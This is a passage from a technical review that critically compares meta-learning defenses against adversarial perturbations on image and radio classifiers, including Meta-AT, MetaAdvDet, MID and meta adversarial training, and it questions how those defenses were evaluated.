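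Developers can train a model on several kinds of perturbation at once. *MAD* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) cites a method by Maini and colleagues that combines perturbations in three norms into a single attack. Such training covers only the kinds of perturbation that developers anticipated. Meta-learning is supposed to help with unanticipated attacks, after a few examples of a new attack or none at all.

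### Each attack as a task

Peng and colleagues built a method, Meta-AT, and a benchmark, MAD (meta adversarial defense). They ran 30 attacks on the test images of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and kept only the altered images that fooled an ordinarily trained ResNet-18. They dropped attacks that produced too few of these images, which left 29 attacks for CIFAR-10 and 22 for MNIST. Meta-AT could learn from 22 of the CIFAR-10 attacks and 17 of the MNIST attacks during development, and the other seven and five were the "new" attacks for the final test.

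A round of meta-training, which Peng and colleagues call an episode, goes like this:

1. Pick five attacks from the training library.
2. Fine-tune the network on a support set of images altered by those attacks, 15 per class, mixed with clean images.
3. Measure the loss of the fine-tuned network on a query set, which contains clean images and different images altered by one of the five attacks.
4. Use the gradient of that loss to update the starting weights.

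At test time, the network fine-tunes on images from a new attack, with one image per class in each episode. Peng and colleagues call this "5-way, 1-shot", where the five "ways" are attacks, not classes. "1-shot" describes only a single episode, and accuracy took about 60 episodes to settle. If each episode draws fresh images, the network could see up to 600 examples of the new attack.

The benchmark scores a defense by how much of the lost accuracy it recovers:

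defense success rate = (accuracy with defense − accuracy without) / (clean accuracy of the original network − accuracy without)

On new CIFAR-10 attacks, Meta-AT scored an average of 73.0% and adversarial training 62.7%. On new MNIST attacks, the averages were 79.6% and 75.4%. The score can exceed 100% if the defended network does better on attacked images than the original did on clean ones. The original MNIST network had 98.84% clean accuracy, and every stored image had fooled it, so a perfect defense could score at most 101.2%. Peng and colleagues report an average of 101.4% on the MNIST attacks that Meta-AT had learned, so they cannot have calculated the score exactly as described.

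The same idea can be used in radio. A receiver may need to identify a signal's modulation scheme, the way it encodes data, and neural networks do this well. An interfering transmitter can add a weak, carefully shaped perturbation that makes the network misidentify the scheme. The receiver has to respond while operating, with few labelled signals and little computing time. In *Adaptive Meta-learning-based Adversarial Training for Robust Automatic Modulation Classification*, Bamdad, Owfi and Afghah (2025) therefore did the computationally intensive meta-training in advance and left only the inner loop for the receiver to run.

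Bamdad and colleagues built their tasks from five attack algorithms and eleven substitute networks. The interferer has no access to the receiver's network, so it designs its perturbations on a substitute in the hope that they also work on the receiver. Each pairing of an algorithm with a substitute gives a different set of perturbations. They used 50 of the 55 pairings for meta-training and the other five for testing. They tried MAML, first-order MAML and Reptile, a simpler method that trains on one task for several steps and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the trained weights.

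The meta-learned classifiers needed two labelled signals per modulation type. To reach the same accuracy, an adversarially trained classifier needed 30, one trained only on clean signals needed 60, and one with no earlier training needed 320. The meta-learned classifiers adapted in about 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for the adversarially trained classifier. Preparing them took longer, at 600 seconds for first-order MAML and 899 for full MAML, against 418 for adversarial training. First-order MAML would have to adapt to about 180 new attacks before its total computing time matched that of adversarial training, but adaptation time matters more for a receiver in use.

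A defender can also try only to recognise attacked inputs, which is an easier goal. *MetaAdvDet* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector trained to label each image as real or adversarial. The detector doesn't identify what an adversarial image originally showed, so whoever runs the classifier still needs another way to handle flagged images.

MetaAdvDet works much like MAML. For each task, a copy of a small master network trains for 12 steps on real images and adversarial images from one attack. The master network then takes one step, using the summed query-set gradients from 30 such tasks. To adapt to a new attack, the detector fine-tunes for 20 steps on one or five real images and the same number of adversarial ones.

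Zhang and colleagues object to adapting a network while it is in use, because a defender facing an unknown attack has no labelled examples of it. Their method, Meta Invariance Defense (MID), uses meta-learning only during training and then freezes the network. It starts with an ordinarily trained "teacher" network and trains a "student" to produce the same features for an attacked image as the teacher does for the clean original. A decoder turns the student's features back into an image, and the teacher's features for that image must match its features for the clean original. The student's features must also lead to the right label.

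The meta-learning lies in how MID combines attacks. At each step it holds back one attack from a small pool, takes a trial training step against the others, and measures how well the result copes with the one it held back. If x′ is an image altered by the practice attacks and x″ one altered by the attack in reserve, the objective is

min over θ of L(x′, θ) + L(x″, θ − α∇L(x′, θ))

For a small step size α, this is approximately

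L(x′, θ) + L(x″, θ) − α ∇L(x′, θ) · ∇L(x″, θ)

The first two terms are the ordinary training losses on the two sets of images. The last term favors weights for which the two gradients point in similar directions. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their dot product is 0.8, and with α = 0.1 the last term lowers the objective by 0.08. If the second gradient were (−0.8, 0.6), the term would raise the objective by 0.08, because a step that helped against the practice attacks would make the network worse against the other attack. Zhang and colleagues hope that weights chosen this way make the network respond to features that many attacks leave intact.

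### How new are the new attacks?

The names of attacks can make a test look harder than it is. One of the five new attacks on MNIST is a version of TI-FGSM, which averages gradients over shifted or resized images so that perturbations also work on other networks. It differs from the TI-FGSM in the training library only in its resize rate. Another new attack, EOT-PGD, is PGD with gradients averaged over random draws, and PGD was also in the library.

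The individual results are more informative than the averages, but readers have to calculate them from a combined score. Peng and colleagues multiply the defense success rate by e^(−t), where t is the time in hours. Adversarial training took 2.73 hours on CIFAR-10, so its score is about 6.5% of its success rate. For Meta-AT they count only the 0.021 hours it takes to adapt, so its score is close to its success rate. They leave out meta-training, which would take 2.8 hours for the default 50 epochs of 100 episodes at the stated two seconds per episode.

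With this penalty divided out, the MNIST results vary widely between attacks. Meta-AT scored above 100% on TI-FGSM, EOT-PGD and FAB, but adversarial training scored 98% or 99% on each, so there was almost no room for improvement. On GeoDA, a black-box attack that works by querying the network, Meta-AT scored about 62% and adversarial training 58%. Meta-AT scored only about 27% on the attack least like the others, which shifts or rotates the digits instead of adding noise. Adversarial training scored 23% on that attack, and YOPO, a faster variant of adversarial training, scored 50%.

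The next table does the same for the seven new attacks on CIFAR-10.

| New attack | Meta-AT | Adversarial training | YOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein (moves brightness between pixels) | 98% | 84% | 55% |
| Shadow attack (large but natural-looking changes) | 95% | 84% | 58% |
| GeoDA | 95% | 84% | 57% |
| One-pixel attack | 71% | 63% | 43% |
| EOT-PGD | 71% | 57% | 43% |
| FAB | 55% | 44% | 42% |
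| Universal perturbation (one pattern for all images) | 26% | 23% | 32% |

Meta-AT beats adversarial training in every row, usually by 8 to 14 points. Its scores don't match how new each attack seems very closely. It did well against Wasserstein perturbations, which look quite different from the attacks in the library, and worse against EOT-PGD, although it scored 98% on PGD itself. The strength of each attack may have mattered as much as its type, but it is hard to tell because the published list of attacks gives a norm for each one but no perturbation budget.

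In the radio experiment, "unseen attack" means a new source of a known type of perturbation, because no attack algorithm was new. Each of the five algorithms was paired with each of eleven substitute networks, and the test held out only five pairings, so at least six pairings for each algorithm remained in the training set. At most, the test could have held out all five pairings of one substitute network, making only that network new.

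Ma and colleagues split their attacks more carefully, putting similar attacks in the same group. The training group had nine attacks, including FGSM, PGD, JSMA and C&W, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network. The test group had five others, including spatial distortion and a "semantic" attack that inverts an image's colours.

They also ran a test in which the attacks stayed the same and only the network under attack changed, which is close to what the radio experiment may have measured. It was clearly easier. With one example of each kind, the CIFAR-10 detector scored between 0.83 and 0.85 when the network was new, but 0.685 when the attacks were. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of images labelled real that are real) and recall (the share of real images the detector labels as real):

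F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of 0.685 is only slightly better than the 0.667 a detector would get by calling every image real. Half the test images are real, so that detector would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The table compares the detectors on the new attacks. NeuralFP and TransformDet are earlier detection methods, and the plain network is the same small network that MetaAdvDet uses, trained conventionally on a balanced set of images.

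| Detector | CIFAR-10, 1 example | CIFAR-10, 5 examples | MNIST, 1 example | MNIST, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.536 | 0.643 | 0.797 | 0.808 |
| NeuralFP | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.780 | 0.906 |
| TransformDet | 0.662 | 0.697 | 0.840 | 0.904 |
| MetaAdvDet | 0.685 | 0.791 | 0.987 | 0.993 |

With one example, none of these detectors did much better on CIFAR-10 than calling every image real. With five, MetaAdvDet scored well above the others. Surprisingly, it did best on the attacks that differed most from its training set, with five-example scores of 0.920 on spatial distortions and 0.855 on inverted colours. It scored 0.735 on NewtonFool, which uses the network's gradients, as many of the training attacks do. Strange-looking images may be easier to spot. That would help a detector but not a classifier, which still has to recognise what the image shows, and it may be why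 Meta-AT did so poorly against spatial changes on MNIST.

MID had the smallest training pool, made up of PGD and MIM (PGD with momentum), each in a targeted version, where the attacker chooses the wrong label, and an untargeted one. Zhang and colleagues count several closely related attacks as unknown, including FGSM, BIM (which repeats FGSM in small steps) and half of AutoAttack. Good results on these are weak evidence that MID can handle a very different attack.

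Zhang and colleagues did include some more distant attacks. On CIFAR-10, MID scored 50.4% against stAdv, which shifts pixels around, and adversarial training scored 47.5%. Against AdvDrop they scored 16.3% and 12.6%, so MID was slightly better but nearly as vulnerable. MID's worst result is not always better than that of other defenses, although Zhang and colleagues claim it is. In their own table, its lowest score on MNIST was 58.8%, under JSMA, while the lowest score of another defense, ARN, was 83.3%. ARN's lowest score was also higher on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

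### Faster adaptation or a better start?

A meta-learned model can beat an adversarially trained one after adaptation for two reasons. It may learn more from each example of the new attack, which is the aim of MAML, or it may have been more robust before it saw any. To tell which, researchers have to measure both models' robustness before and after adaptation.

Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) provide such measurements in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, a follow-up to the radio work. They trained classifiers on one set of simulated signals and tested them on another with harder channel conditions, using seven modulation types that appear in both. They kept the same attack algorithms and the same split into 50 training and five test pairings. The table gives the share of signals each classifier got wrong. Random guessing among the seven types would give an error rate of 0.857.

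| Training before use | No adaptation | 5 labelled signals per type | 10 labelled signals per type | Improvement with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.857 | 0.828 | 0.795 | 0.062 |
| Clean signals | 0.796 | 0.691 | 0.638 | 0.158 |
| Adversarial training | 0.660 | 0.635 | 0.580 | 0.080 |
| Meta-learning | 0.536 | 0.505 | 0.452 | 0.084 |

The meta-learned classifier led the adversarially trained one by 0.124 before either had adapted, and by 0.128 after ten examples of each type. Both improved by almost the same amount, so nearly all of the advantage came from the starting weights, and there is hardly any sign that the meta-learned classifier learned faster. The classifier trained on clean signals, which had the most room to improve, gained the most from the ten examples.

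Owfi and colleagues also tried a better way to adapt, which uses the many unlabelled signals that a receiver picks up. A second network learns to predict from the classifier's features whether a signal came from the training data or the new environment, and the classifier learns features that make this impossible. With ten labelled signals per type, the error rate was then 0.391 for meta-learning and 0.520 for adversarial training. Both rates were again lower than before, and the gap stayed at about 0.13.

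The earlier radio results fit the same explanation. Bamdad and colleagues found that their meta-learned classifiers did better with no examples of the new attack than the two pretrained alternatives did with ten per type. A model with this head start will need few examples to reach a given accuracy. Its advantage in labelled signals was also smaller in the follow-up. It needed eight per type against 27 with ordinary fine-tuning, and five against 15 with the better method, compared with two against 30 in the earlier study.

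The head start may have little to do with meta-learning. In the first radio experiment, adversarial training used one specific attack, while meta-learning used 50 pairings. An obvious control would be to pool the 50 sets of attacked signals and train a classifier on them in the usual way. Bamdad and colleagues mention an earlier radio defense that does something similar. They argue that it shouldn't have been called meta-learning because it only averages the loss over several tasks, but they don't compare their method with it. Owfi and colleagues describe their baseline as standard adversarial training on clean and perturbed signals, and they don't include a pooled version either.

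MAD comes closer, because adversarial training there used images from the whole range of learned attacks. But only Meta-AT received examples of the new attacks. Fine-tuning the adversarially trained network on the same examples would have been easy, and without that comparison, the 10-point difference on CIFAR-10 could have several causes. Adaptation to new attacks may not be one of them, since Meta-AT led by 10.3 points on new attacks and by 10.9 on attacks it had already learned. It also had higher accuracy on clean images (88.6% against 82.8%), so it seems to have been a better classifier overall.

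The other baselines in MAD are too weak to be useful comparisons. ATTA, which saves time by reusing perturbations from earlier passes through the data, had 10.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training. Random guessing among ten classes would do about as well, so something had gone wrong in training, and ATTA can't be judged by its 10.4% score on new attacks. YOPO had 55.3% clean accuracy. The main baseline is called "adversarial training", but it trained on stored images instead of finding new perturbations at every step, as standard adversarial training does.

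The experiment with MetaAdvDet is better controlled, and its result is more favourable to meta-learning. The plain network in the table of detectors had the same architecture, was trained on the same attacks, and was fine-tuned on the same few examples. With five examples on CIFAR-10, MetaAdvDet scored 0.791 and the plain network scored 0.643. Ma and colleagues also varied the number of fine-tuning steps, and MetaAdvDet did better after one step than the plain network did after any number they tried. This is the quick adaptation that meta-learning is meant to produce, though only for detecting attacked images.

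As a control, Zhang and colleagues removed MID's parts one at a time. With every part removed, the method becomes ordinary training on the same pool of attacks, so adding back only the meta-learning shows what it contributes. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10, calculated from their individual results. Targeted C&W has its own column because it distorts the average.

| Version | Four known attacks | Six unknown attacks | Targeted C&W |
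|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 59.9% | 49.6% | 41.8% |
| With meta-learning | 60.1% | 51.6% | 64.6% |
| Full MID | 61.6% | 54.3% | 64.5% |

Meta-learning made no real difference on the known attacks and added two points on most of the unknown ones. The 23-point gain on targeted C&W is hard to interpret, since untargeted C&W rose by less than three. The teacher network and feature matching added almost three more points on the six unknown attacks. So holding back an attack during training seems to improve generalisation a little, as the theory predicts, but it accounts for less than half of MID's advantage over pooled training on those six attacks.

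### Who were the test images made for?

None of the main results for models that adapt to new attacks come from a white-box attack on the adapted weights. The discussion so far has accepted the measured accuracies as reported.

Peng and colleagues made MAD's test images before any defense existed, choosing perturbations that fooled one ordinarily trained ResNet-18. Meta-AT's objective includes a maximum over perturbations of the adapted model, but the experiment never searches for that maximum. A score of 73% means that the adapted network's accuracy on the perturbed images was 73% of the original network's accuracy on clean images. Because the perturbations were made to fool the original network, they may fail simply because the network has changed. Standard tests of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training use attacks computed against the trained network itself, so its published robust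 accuracy can't be compared with the MAD scores.

The radio experiments also use perturbations from substitute networks, which is reasonable there because an interferer has no access to the receiver's weights. Bamdad and colleagues state this limit. The real threat is still stronger than the test, because their substitutes were all trained on clean signals. An interferer who had read the paper could meta-train its own substitute, adapt it to a first attack, and design a second attack against the adapted network. In the published tests, the attack stays the same after the receiver adapts, so a receiver whose training objective averages over attacks is never tested against an opponent who picks the worst one.

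Ma and colleagues also designed an attack on the detector itself. They joined the image classifier and the detector into one model with an extra output for "adversarial", so that an attacker could search for an image that fools both. However, the attack used the master network's weights, and they then fine-tuned the detector on a few of the resulting images before testing it, so the attack did not target the weights being tested. A stronger attacker would repeat the attack on the fine-tuned detector, whose weights it could work out if it knew which images were used for fine-tuning.

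MID's weights are fixed because it doesn't adapt, so attacking them directly should be straightforward. Zhang and colleagues say they attacked MID directly in their white-box tests, but they also say that the attacks came from the teacher network and stayed fixed during testing. The results fit the second description better. On CIFAR-10, MID classified 64.5% of clean images correctly and 69.9% of images under untargeted PGD. A competent attack on MID's own weights would not raise accuracy by five points, because it could leave an image unchanged if every change helped the classifier.

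The black-box results raise the same doubt. MID's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.3% in the white-box tests and 56.0% in the black-box ones. Adversarial training had a much larger drop, from 54.3% to 31.8%. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an interesting property of the attacks and suggest that defenses learn less about black-box attackers. Lower accuracy under black-box attacks is also a common sign of gradient masking, though here the white-box attack may have targeted the wrong network.

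Their default budget, which allows changes of up to 0.3 of the pixel range, makes the numbers even harder to accept. That budget is common for handwritten digits but far above the usual one for CIFAR-10, and they give no separate value for photographs. If the default applied there too, MID's 53.3% under AutoAttack would be a far stronger result than any on RobustBench, where the best network reaches about 74% at the much smaller budget. More likely, AutoAttack never ran against MID's own weights. In that case, the comparison with adversarial training, which scored 50.9%, shows only which network was less affected by adversarial images made for another network.

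## Can meta-learning make adversarial training itself cheaper or stronger?

Some methods use meta-learning only during training, to tune part of the procedure, such as the attack, the noise added to images or the rule for updating weights. They produce an ordinary classifier whose weights stay fixed in use.

A classifier with fixed weights is easier to evaluate than one that changes in use. The learned attacker or noise generator is not used for classification, so the gradients for a test attack pass only through the classifier, and AutoAttack runs as intended. If a model optimises its weights in use, the evaluator has to differentiate through that optimisation or approximate it, and a poor approximation makes the defense look stronger than it is. Anyone who has the fixed weights can also rerun a doubtful test later with a better attack. However, few of the researchers below ran the strongest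 tests themselves.

### A trained attacker in place of PGD

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into PGD, which attacks every image from scratch. But the attacks in a batch are similar, since they all target the same network and try to raise the same loss. In *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to produce the perturbations. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) had already trained a small attack network against a classifier.

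The most useful version of the attacker looks at gradients. A training step goes as follows:

1. Run the clean image through the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels.
2. Give the image and this gradient to the attacker network, which outputs a perturbation. Its last layer is scaled so that no pixel can change by more than ε.
3. Run the perturbed image through the classifier and compute the loss.
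4. Update the attacker's weights to raise this loss and the classifier's weights to lower it.

In step 4, the attacker's gradient flows back through the classifier to the perturbed pixels, then into the attacker network. A two-step attacker takes a second gradient at the perturbed image and adjusts the perturbation. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, slightly below 8/255.

| Training attack | Clean | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
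|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | not given | 1,311 |
| Learned, sees only the image | 94.53% | 0.01% | not given | 294 |
| Learned, one gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 618 |
| Learned, two gradients | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 805 |

The two-step attacker reduced training time by 39% and raised robust accuracy by seven points, but Jiang and colleagues took the PGD-trained network's accuracy from Mądry and colleagues instead of training that network themselves. Their CIFAR-100 experiment is better evidence because they trained both networks. There, accuracy under 100-step PGD rose from 22.06% to 29.75%, training time fell by a similar amount, and clean accuracy dropped by 1.7 points.

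The attacker that saw only the image gave the classifier no protection against PGD, so the attacker needs gradient information. With two gradients, the learned attacker was nearly as strong as 100-step PGD. It reduced its own classifier's accuracy to 52.71%, compared with 52.12% for PGD.

Jiang and colleagues also added a learned attacker to adversarial interpolation training, which alters both images and labels. The resulting CIFAR-10 network scored 79.20% under 100-step PGD and 73.46% under C&W. These attacks probably failed to find the worst perturbations, because even the lower score would almost match the 73.71% at the top of RobustBench, and that model used 300 million synthetic images while this network used none of them. The original interpolation method, without a learned attacker, scored 75.33% under 20-step PGD but only 61.69% under C&W, so the choice of attack made a large difference.

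Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, first checked that a better attack in training gives a more robust network. They let PGD search for a good step size at every step, and used this stronger attack to test two networks that classify handwritten digits. The network trained with ordinary PGD scored 86.09%, and the one trained with the stronger attack scored 88.00%. The search takes too much computation for routine use, so they trained a small recurrent network to choose each step instead:

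δₜ = tanh(V hₜ) and hₜ₊₁ = tanh(U gₜ + W hₜ)

For one pixel value, gₜ is the gradient at step t, δₜ is the change to make, and hₜ is a short memory of earlier gradients. All pixel values share the matrices U, V and W, but each has its own memory. There are only 120 parameters, which corresponds to a memory of ten numbers (100 parameters for W, and ten each for U and V). The equations have no constant terms, because a constant would keep changing a pixel after it had reached its worst value and the gradient had vanished.

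Xiong and Hsieh train this attacker by adding up the classifier's losses after every step of the attack, with more weight on later steps, and backpropagating through the whole sequence. An epoch took 269 seconds, compared with 1,972 for an earlier learned attacker with almost 5,000 times as many parameters. But each step still requires a gradient from the classifier, so a ten-step learned attack requires at least as many gradient computations as ten-step PGD. The method is therefore better suited to strengthening training than to speeding it up, and Xiong and Hsieh report consistent gains over both PGD training and TRADES.

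In *LAS-AT* (2022), a strategy network chooses the attack settings for each image according to how robust the classifier currently is. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on three datasets.

### Universal perturbations and patches

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model on most images, like a translucent sticker on a camera lens. A universal patch covers only a small area but can change it completely, like a printed sign in a street scene. The attacker's problem is

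max over ξ in S of E [ L(θ, F(x, ξ, r), y) ]

where ξ is the pattern, S the set of allowed patterns, F the function that applies ξ to image x, and r a random choice such as where to place a patch. In ordinary adversarial training the maximum is inside the average, so each image has its own perturbation and the attacker needs gradients from that image alone. Here the maximum is outside, and the attacker has to try each pattern on many images.

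*Meta Adversarial Training* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) tested models with an attack that searches for a pattern over 2,500 steps of 64 images each, which requires 160,000 image gradients. An ordinary five-step attack on a training batch of 128 images requires 640, so running the full search at every training step would take 250 times as much computation. Running it only once wouldn't work either, because the best pattern depends on the model's weights, and a model trained on a fixed set of patterns can learn to resist those while staying vulnerable to others.

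The weights change only slightly in one training step, however, so a pattern that worked a moment ago is a good place to start looking for the next one. Meta adversarial training (MAT) keeps a library of patterns that changes along with the model. For each training image, it does the following:

1. Draw five patterns at random from the library of 1,000, and keep the one that gives the highest loss on this image.
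2. Improve that pattern with five small gradient-sign steps.
3. Apply the improved pattern to the image and take an ordinary training step on the result.
4. Move the stored pattern a quarter of the way towards the improved one.

If a stored pixel value is 0.40 and step 2 changes it to 0.60, the library will hold 0.45 afterwards. This update follows the Reptile rule, which is usually used to learn starting weights but is used here to learn starting points for an attack. Step 2 uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pattern's pixels, and step 3 uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Step 4 only takes an average, so the method needs no second derivatives.

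Each pattern also has its own step size and target class (the wrong answer it is meant to produce). Without these differences, many patterns might exploit the same weakness.

An adversarial training step with a five-step attack takes six forward and six backward passes through the network. MAT adds five forward passes to choose among the five patterns, for a total of 17 instead of 12. Drawing only one pattern avoids the extra passes.

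The main experiment used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel images, with patches covering 14% of each image. The test attack had four versions. The first started from random patches, and the second from shrunken photographs. The third allowed only smooth patterns, and the fourth reused patches that had worked earlier in training. For the first three, Metzen and colleagues tried seven step sizes and three momentum settings on every model.

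| Training | Clean | Attack from random patches | Attack from photographs | Worst of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Adversarial training | 57% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Shared adversarial training | 58% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| Universal adversarial training | 49% | 41% | 9% | 9% |
| MAT | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% |
| MAT, library starts as random noise | 58% | 56% | 32% | 23% |

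Shared adversarial training computes a new pattern for each batch, while universal adversarial training keeps a single pattern and updates it once per step. Universal adversarial training would have seemed fairly robust, at 41%, if the evaluators had used only random starting patches.

MAT's lead is very large, but the meta-learning rule accounts for little of it. When Metzen and colleagues completely replaced the stored pattern in step 4, instead of moving it a quarter of the way toward the new one, accuracy fell only from 53% to 50%. When they filled the initial library with random noise instead of photographs, accuracy fell to 23%.

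The adversarial training baseline was also weak. Its attacks started from random noise and took five steps, with a step size drawn log-uniformly between 0.0001 and 0.1 of the pixel range. In half of the attacks, no pixel could change by more than about 0.016 of that range, so the patch stayed close to random noise. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune these step sizes much. Shared adversarial training used steps large enough to cross the whole pixel range and still scored 6%, so small steps can't be the only reason the older methods failed.

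MAT's lead was smaller against universal perturbations that could change every pixel by up to 20/255. In the worst case, MAT scored 39%, adversarial training 21% and universal adversarial training 17%. MAT and adversarial training both had 48% clean accuracy, seven percentage points below standard training.

The second task was to detect traffic lights in street scenes. The patch covered 0.45% of the image and never overlapped a traffic light. Metzen and colleagues measured recall, the share of real lights detected, and mean average precision, which also penalises false detections. Patches made a standard detector miss real lights. Universal adversarial training and MAT prevented this equally well, but patches could still cause false detections after universal adversarial training. All the detectors had a mean average precision of 0.41 on clean images. Smooth patches reduced it to 0.16 with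 standard training, 0.26 with universal adversarial training, and 0.39 with MAT when its library started from image crops.

These were digital attacks, which give the attacker full control of the pixels. Metzen and colleagues argue that printed patches should be less dangerous because lighting, distance and angle interfere with them.

### Learned noise for several norms

Training against three norms at once usually means running three attacks on every image. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, reduced this to one by picking a norm at random for each batch. They then used meta-learning to recover the robustness that this shortcut loses. A small generator network adds noise to the training images, but its purpose is the opposite of a learned attacker's, because its noise should help the classifier resist attacks. Each training step has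 three updates:

1. Take a trial step with the classifier on the noisy images.
2. Measure the trial classifier's loss on adversarial examples, and update the generator to reduce it. The gradient flows back through the trial step to the noise and then to the generator.
3. Discard the trial weights, and train the real classifier on the adversarial examples. An extra loss encourages it to give the same prediction for the clean, attacked and noisy versions of an image.

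The budgets on CIFAR-10 were 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, 128/255 in ℓ2 and 2000/255 in ℓ1, which limits the sum of all the changes. Worst-case accuracy in the table is the share of images the classifier gets right under attacks in all three norms. MSD is the single combined attack of Maini and colleagues, mentioned earlier.

| Training | Clean | Worst case | Average over norms | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
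| Most damaging of three attacks | 84.2% | 39.7% | 54.1% | 16.3 |
| MSD | 82.7% | 42.7% | 53.6% | 16.7 |
| One random attack per batch | 86.6% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 5.5 |
| The same, with random noise and the consistency loss | 80.3% | 40.6% | 55.4% | 6.8 |
| The same, with learned noise | 81.7% | 41.4% | 57.2% | 8.4 |

The full method took half as long as MSD and had higher average accuracy, but its worst-case accuracy, which matters more if the attacker can choose the norm, was 1.3 points lower.

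The saving in time comes from the random choice of attack, not from meta-learning. On CIFAR-10, learning the noise added 1.6 hours of training and raised worst-case accuracy by 0.8 points. It helped more on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where it raised worst-case accuracy from 31.1% to 34.2%, matching MSD's 34.1% in half the training time. Adding unlabelled images to the full method helped more on CIFAR-10 than learned noise did, raising worst-case accuracy from 41.4% to 47.2%, but training then took 78.5 hours.

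Madaan and colleagues used AutoAttack for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, but the ℓ1 attacks of the time were weaker than they seemed. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) showed that the usual ℓ1 version of PGD computes its steps without accounting for the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so earlier work had overestimated ℓ1 robustness. Croce and Hein also trained a network that did better under ℓ1 attacks, a comparison Madaan and colleagues call unfair because their own method has to balance three norms. This is a reasonable defense of the training method, but it doesn't make the original ℓ1 scores reliable. The 65.4% they report for ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 may be too high, and worst-case accuracy would also fall if a stronger ℓ1 attack fooled the classifier on images that had withstood the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

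The classifier was also tested on shifted and rotated images, a type of perturbation absent from training. It scored 52.4% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the best baseline's 54.3%, and 65.0% on SVHN, above the best baseline's 58.7%.

### Weights on harmful and helpful perturbations

Adversarial training treats every image as worth attacking. If the label is wrong, though, an attack makes the classifier work even harder to learn the mistake. Zhou, Yang and Wu (2023), in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, give such images a helpful perturbation instead, one that lowers the loss. The method, CAAT, computes both perturbations for every image and combines their losses:

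α × (loss with the harmful perturbation) + β × (loss with the helpful one), with α + β = 1

A small weighting network chooses the weights α and β from six measurements, including the image's current loss and the size of its class. It is trained much like the noise generator. The classifier takes a trial step with the current weights, and CAAT measures the result on a separate set of 300 correctly labelled images per class. CAAT then backpropagates through the trial step to update the weighting network, and the classifier repeats the step with the improved weights.

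On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CAAT reached 71.4% robust accuracy with a ResNet-18, compared with 50.7% for TRADES and 43.6% for PGD training. It also had higher clean accuracy than either. Nearly all of the gain came from the helpful perturbations. Without them, robust accuracy was 42.4% with a fixed budget and 48.1% with a budget that varied between images.

There are good reasons to doubt this result. The test was only a ten-step attack, and CAAT's 71.4% is close to the best result on RobustBench, even though CAAT used a far smaller network and no extra data. Zhou and colleagues also copied the baseline scores from an earlier paper. In another experiment, they gave a fifth of the training images wrong labels, and TRADES scored 62.6%, twelve points more than the copied score for correct labels. Wrong labels should not make a classifier more robust, so the two scores probably come from different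 tests. CAAT led TRADES by nine points in that experiment, compared with 21 points when the TRADES score was the copied one.

Zhou and colleagues do not report training times. CAAT runs two multi-step attacks per image plus the trial step, while adversarial training runs one such attack, so CAAT is likely to take at least twice as long.

### An optimiser that carries robustness to new models

One way to save computation is to run adversarial training once and reuse what was learned. *Learning to Learn from Mistakes* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) replaces the usual weight-update rule with a recurrent network. This learned optimiser takes the gradient for each of a classifier's weights and outputs the change to make to that weight.

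While the optimiser is learning, the classifier's loss includes adversarial examples, and the gradient of that loss updates the optimiser's parameters. Serban and colleagues left out the second derivatives for simplicity, then used the trained optimiser to train new classifiers on clean images only. If the optimiser had learned to make robust updates, these classifiers would resist attacks without needing adversarial examples of their own, which would save seven forward and backward passes per batch compared with seven-step PGD training.

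The tests used handwritten digits, with perturbation limits from 0.05 to 0.3 of the pixel range, and CIFAR-10. The attacks were FGSM and PGD, with seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10. On attacked images, classifiers trained with the learned optimiser had about the same loss as those trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, or slightly less. An optimiser trained only on clean images did clearly worse.

This is weak evidence of robustness. The results are loss curves, not accuracies, and it is unclear whether Adam was also used to train on attacked images. If it was not, matching Adam would show little or no robustness. Training on the digits stopped after 100 steps of 128 images, less than half of one pass through the available data. The learned optimiser also failed on networks with a different activation function or a very different architecture.

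### How the gains compare with later adversarial training

Of these methods, *LAS-AT* and the learned noise generator have AutoAttack results, though the generator has them for only two of its three norms. Metzen and colleagues tested MAT about as rigorously. AutoAttack creates a separate perturbation for each image, so they needed their own set of attacks for universal patterns, which they tuned separately for each model. Jiang and colleagues' main results for their learned attacker rely on PGD and C&W.

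Ordinary adversarial training now outperforms the learned attacker against ℓ∞ perturbations. TRADES scores 53.08% under AutoAttack at ε = 0.031, while the best PGD-trained version of the learned attacker scored 52.12% at the same budget under 100-step PGD, a weaker test. The best network on RobustBench scores 20 points higher than both, though it used far more data and computation. The learned attacker's time saving is no longer unusual either, since the safeguarded one-step method described earlier reached about 50% under AutoAttack with a smaller classifier and no second network to train.

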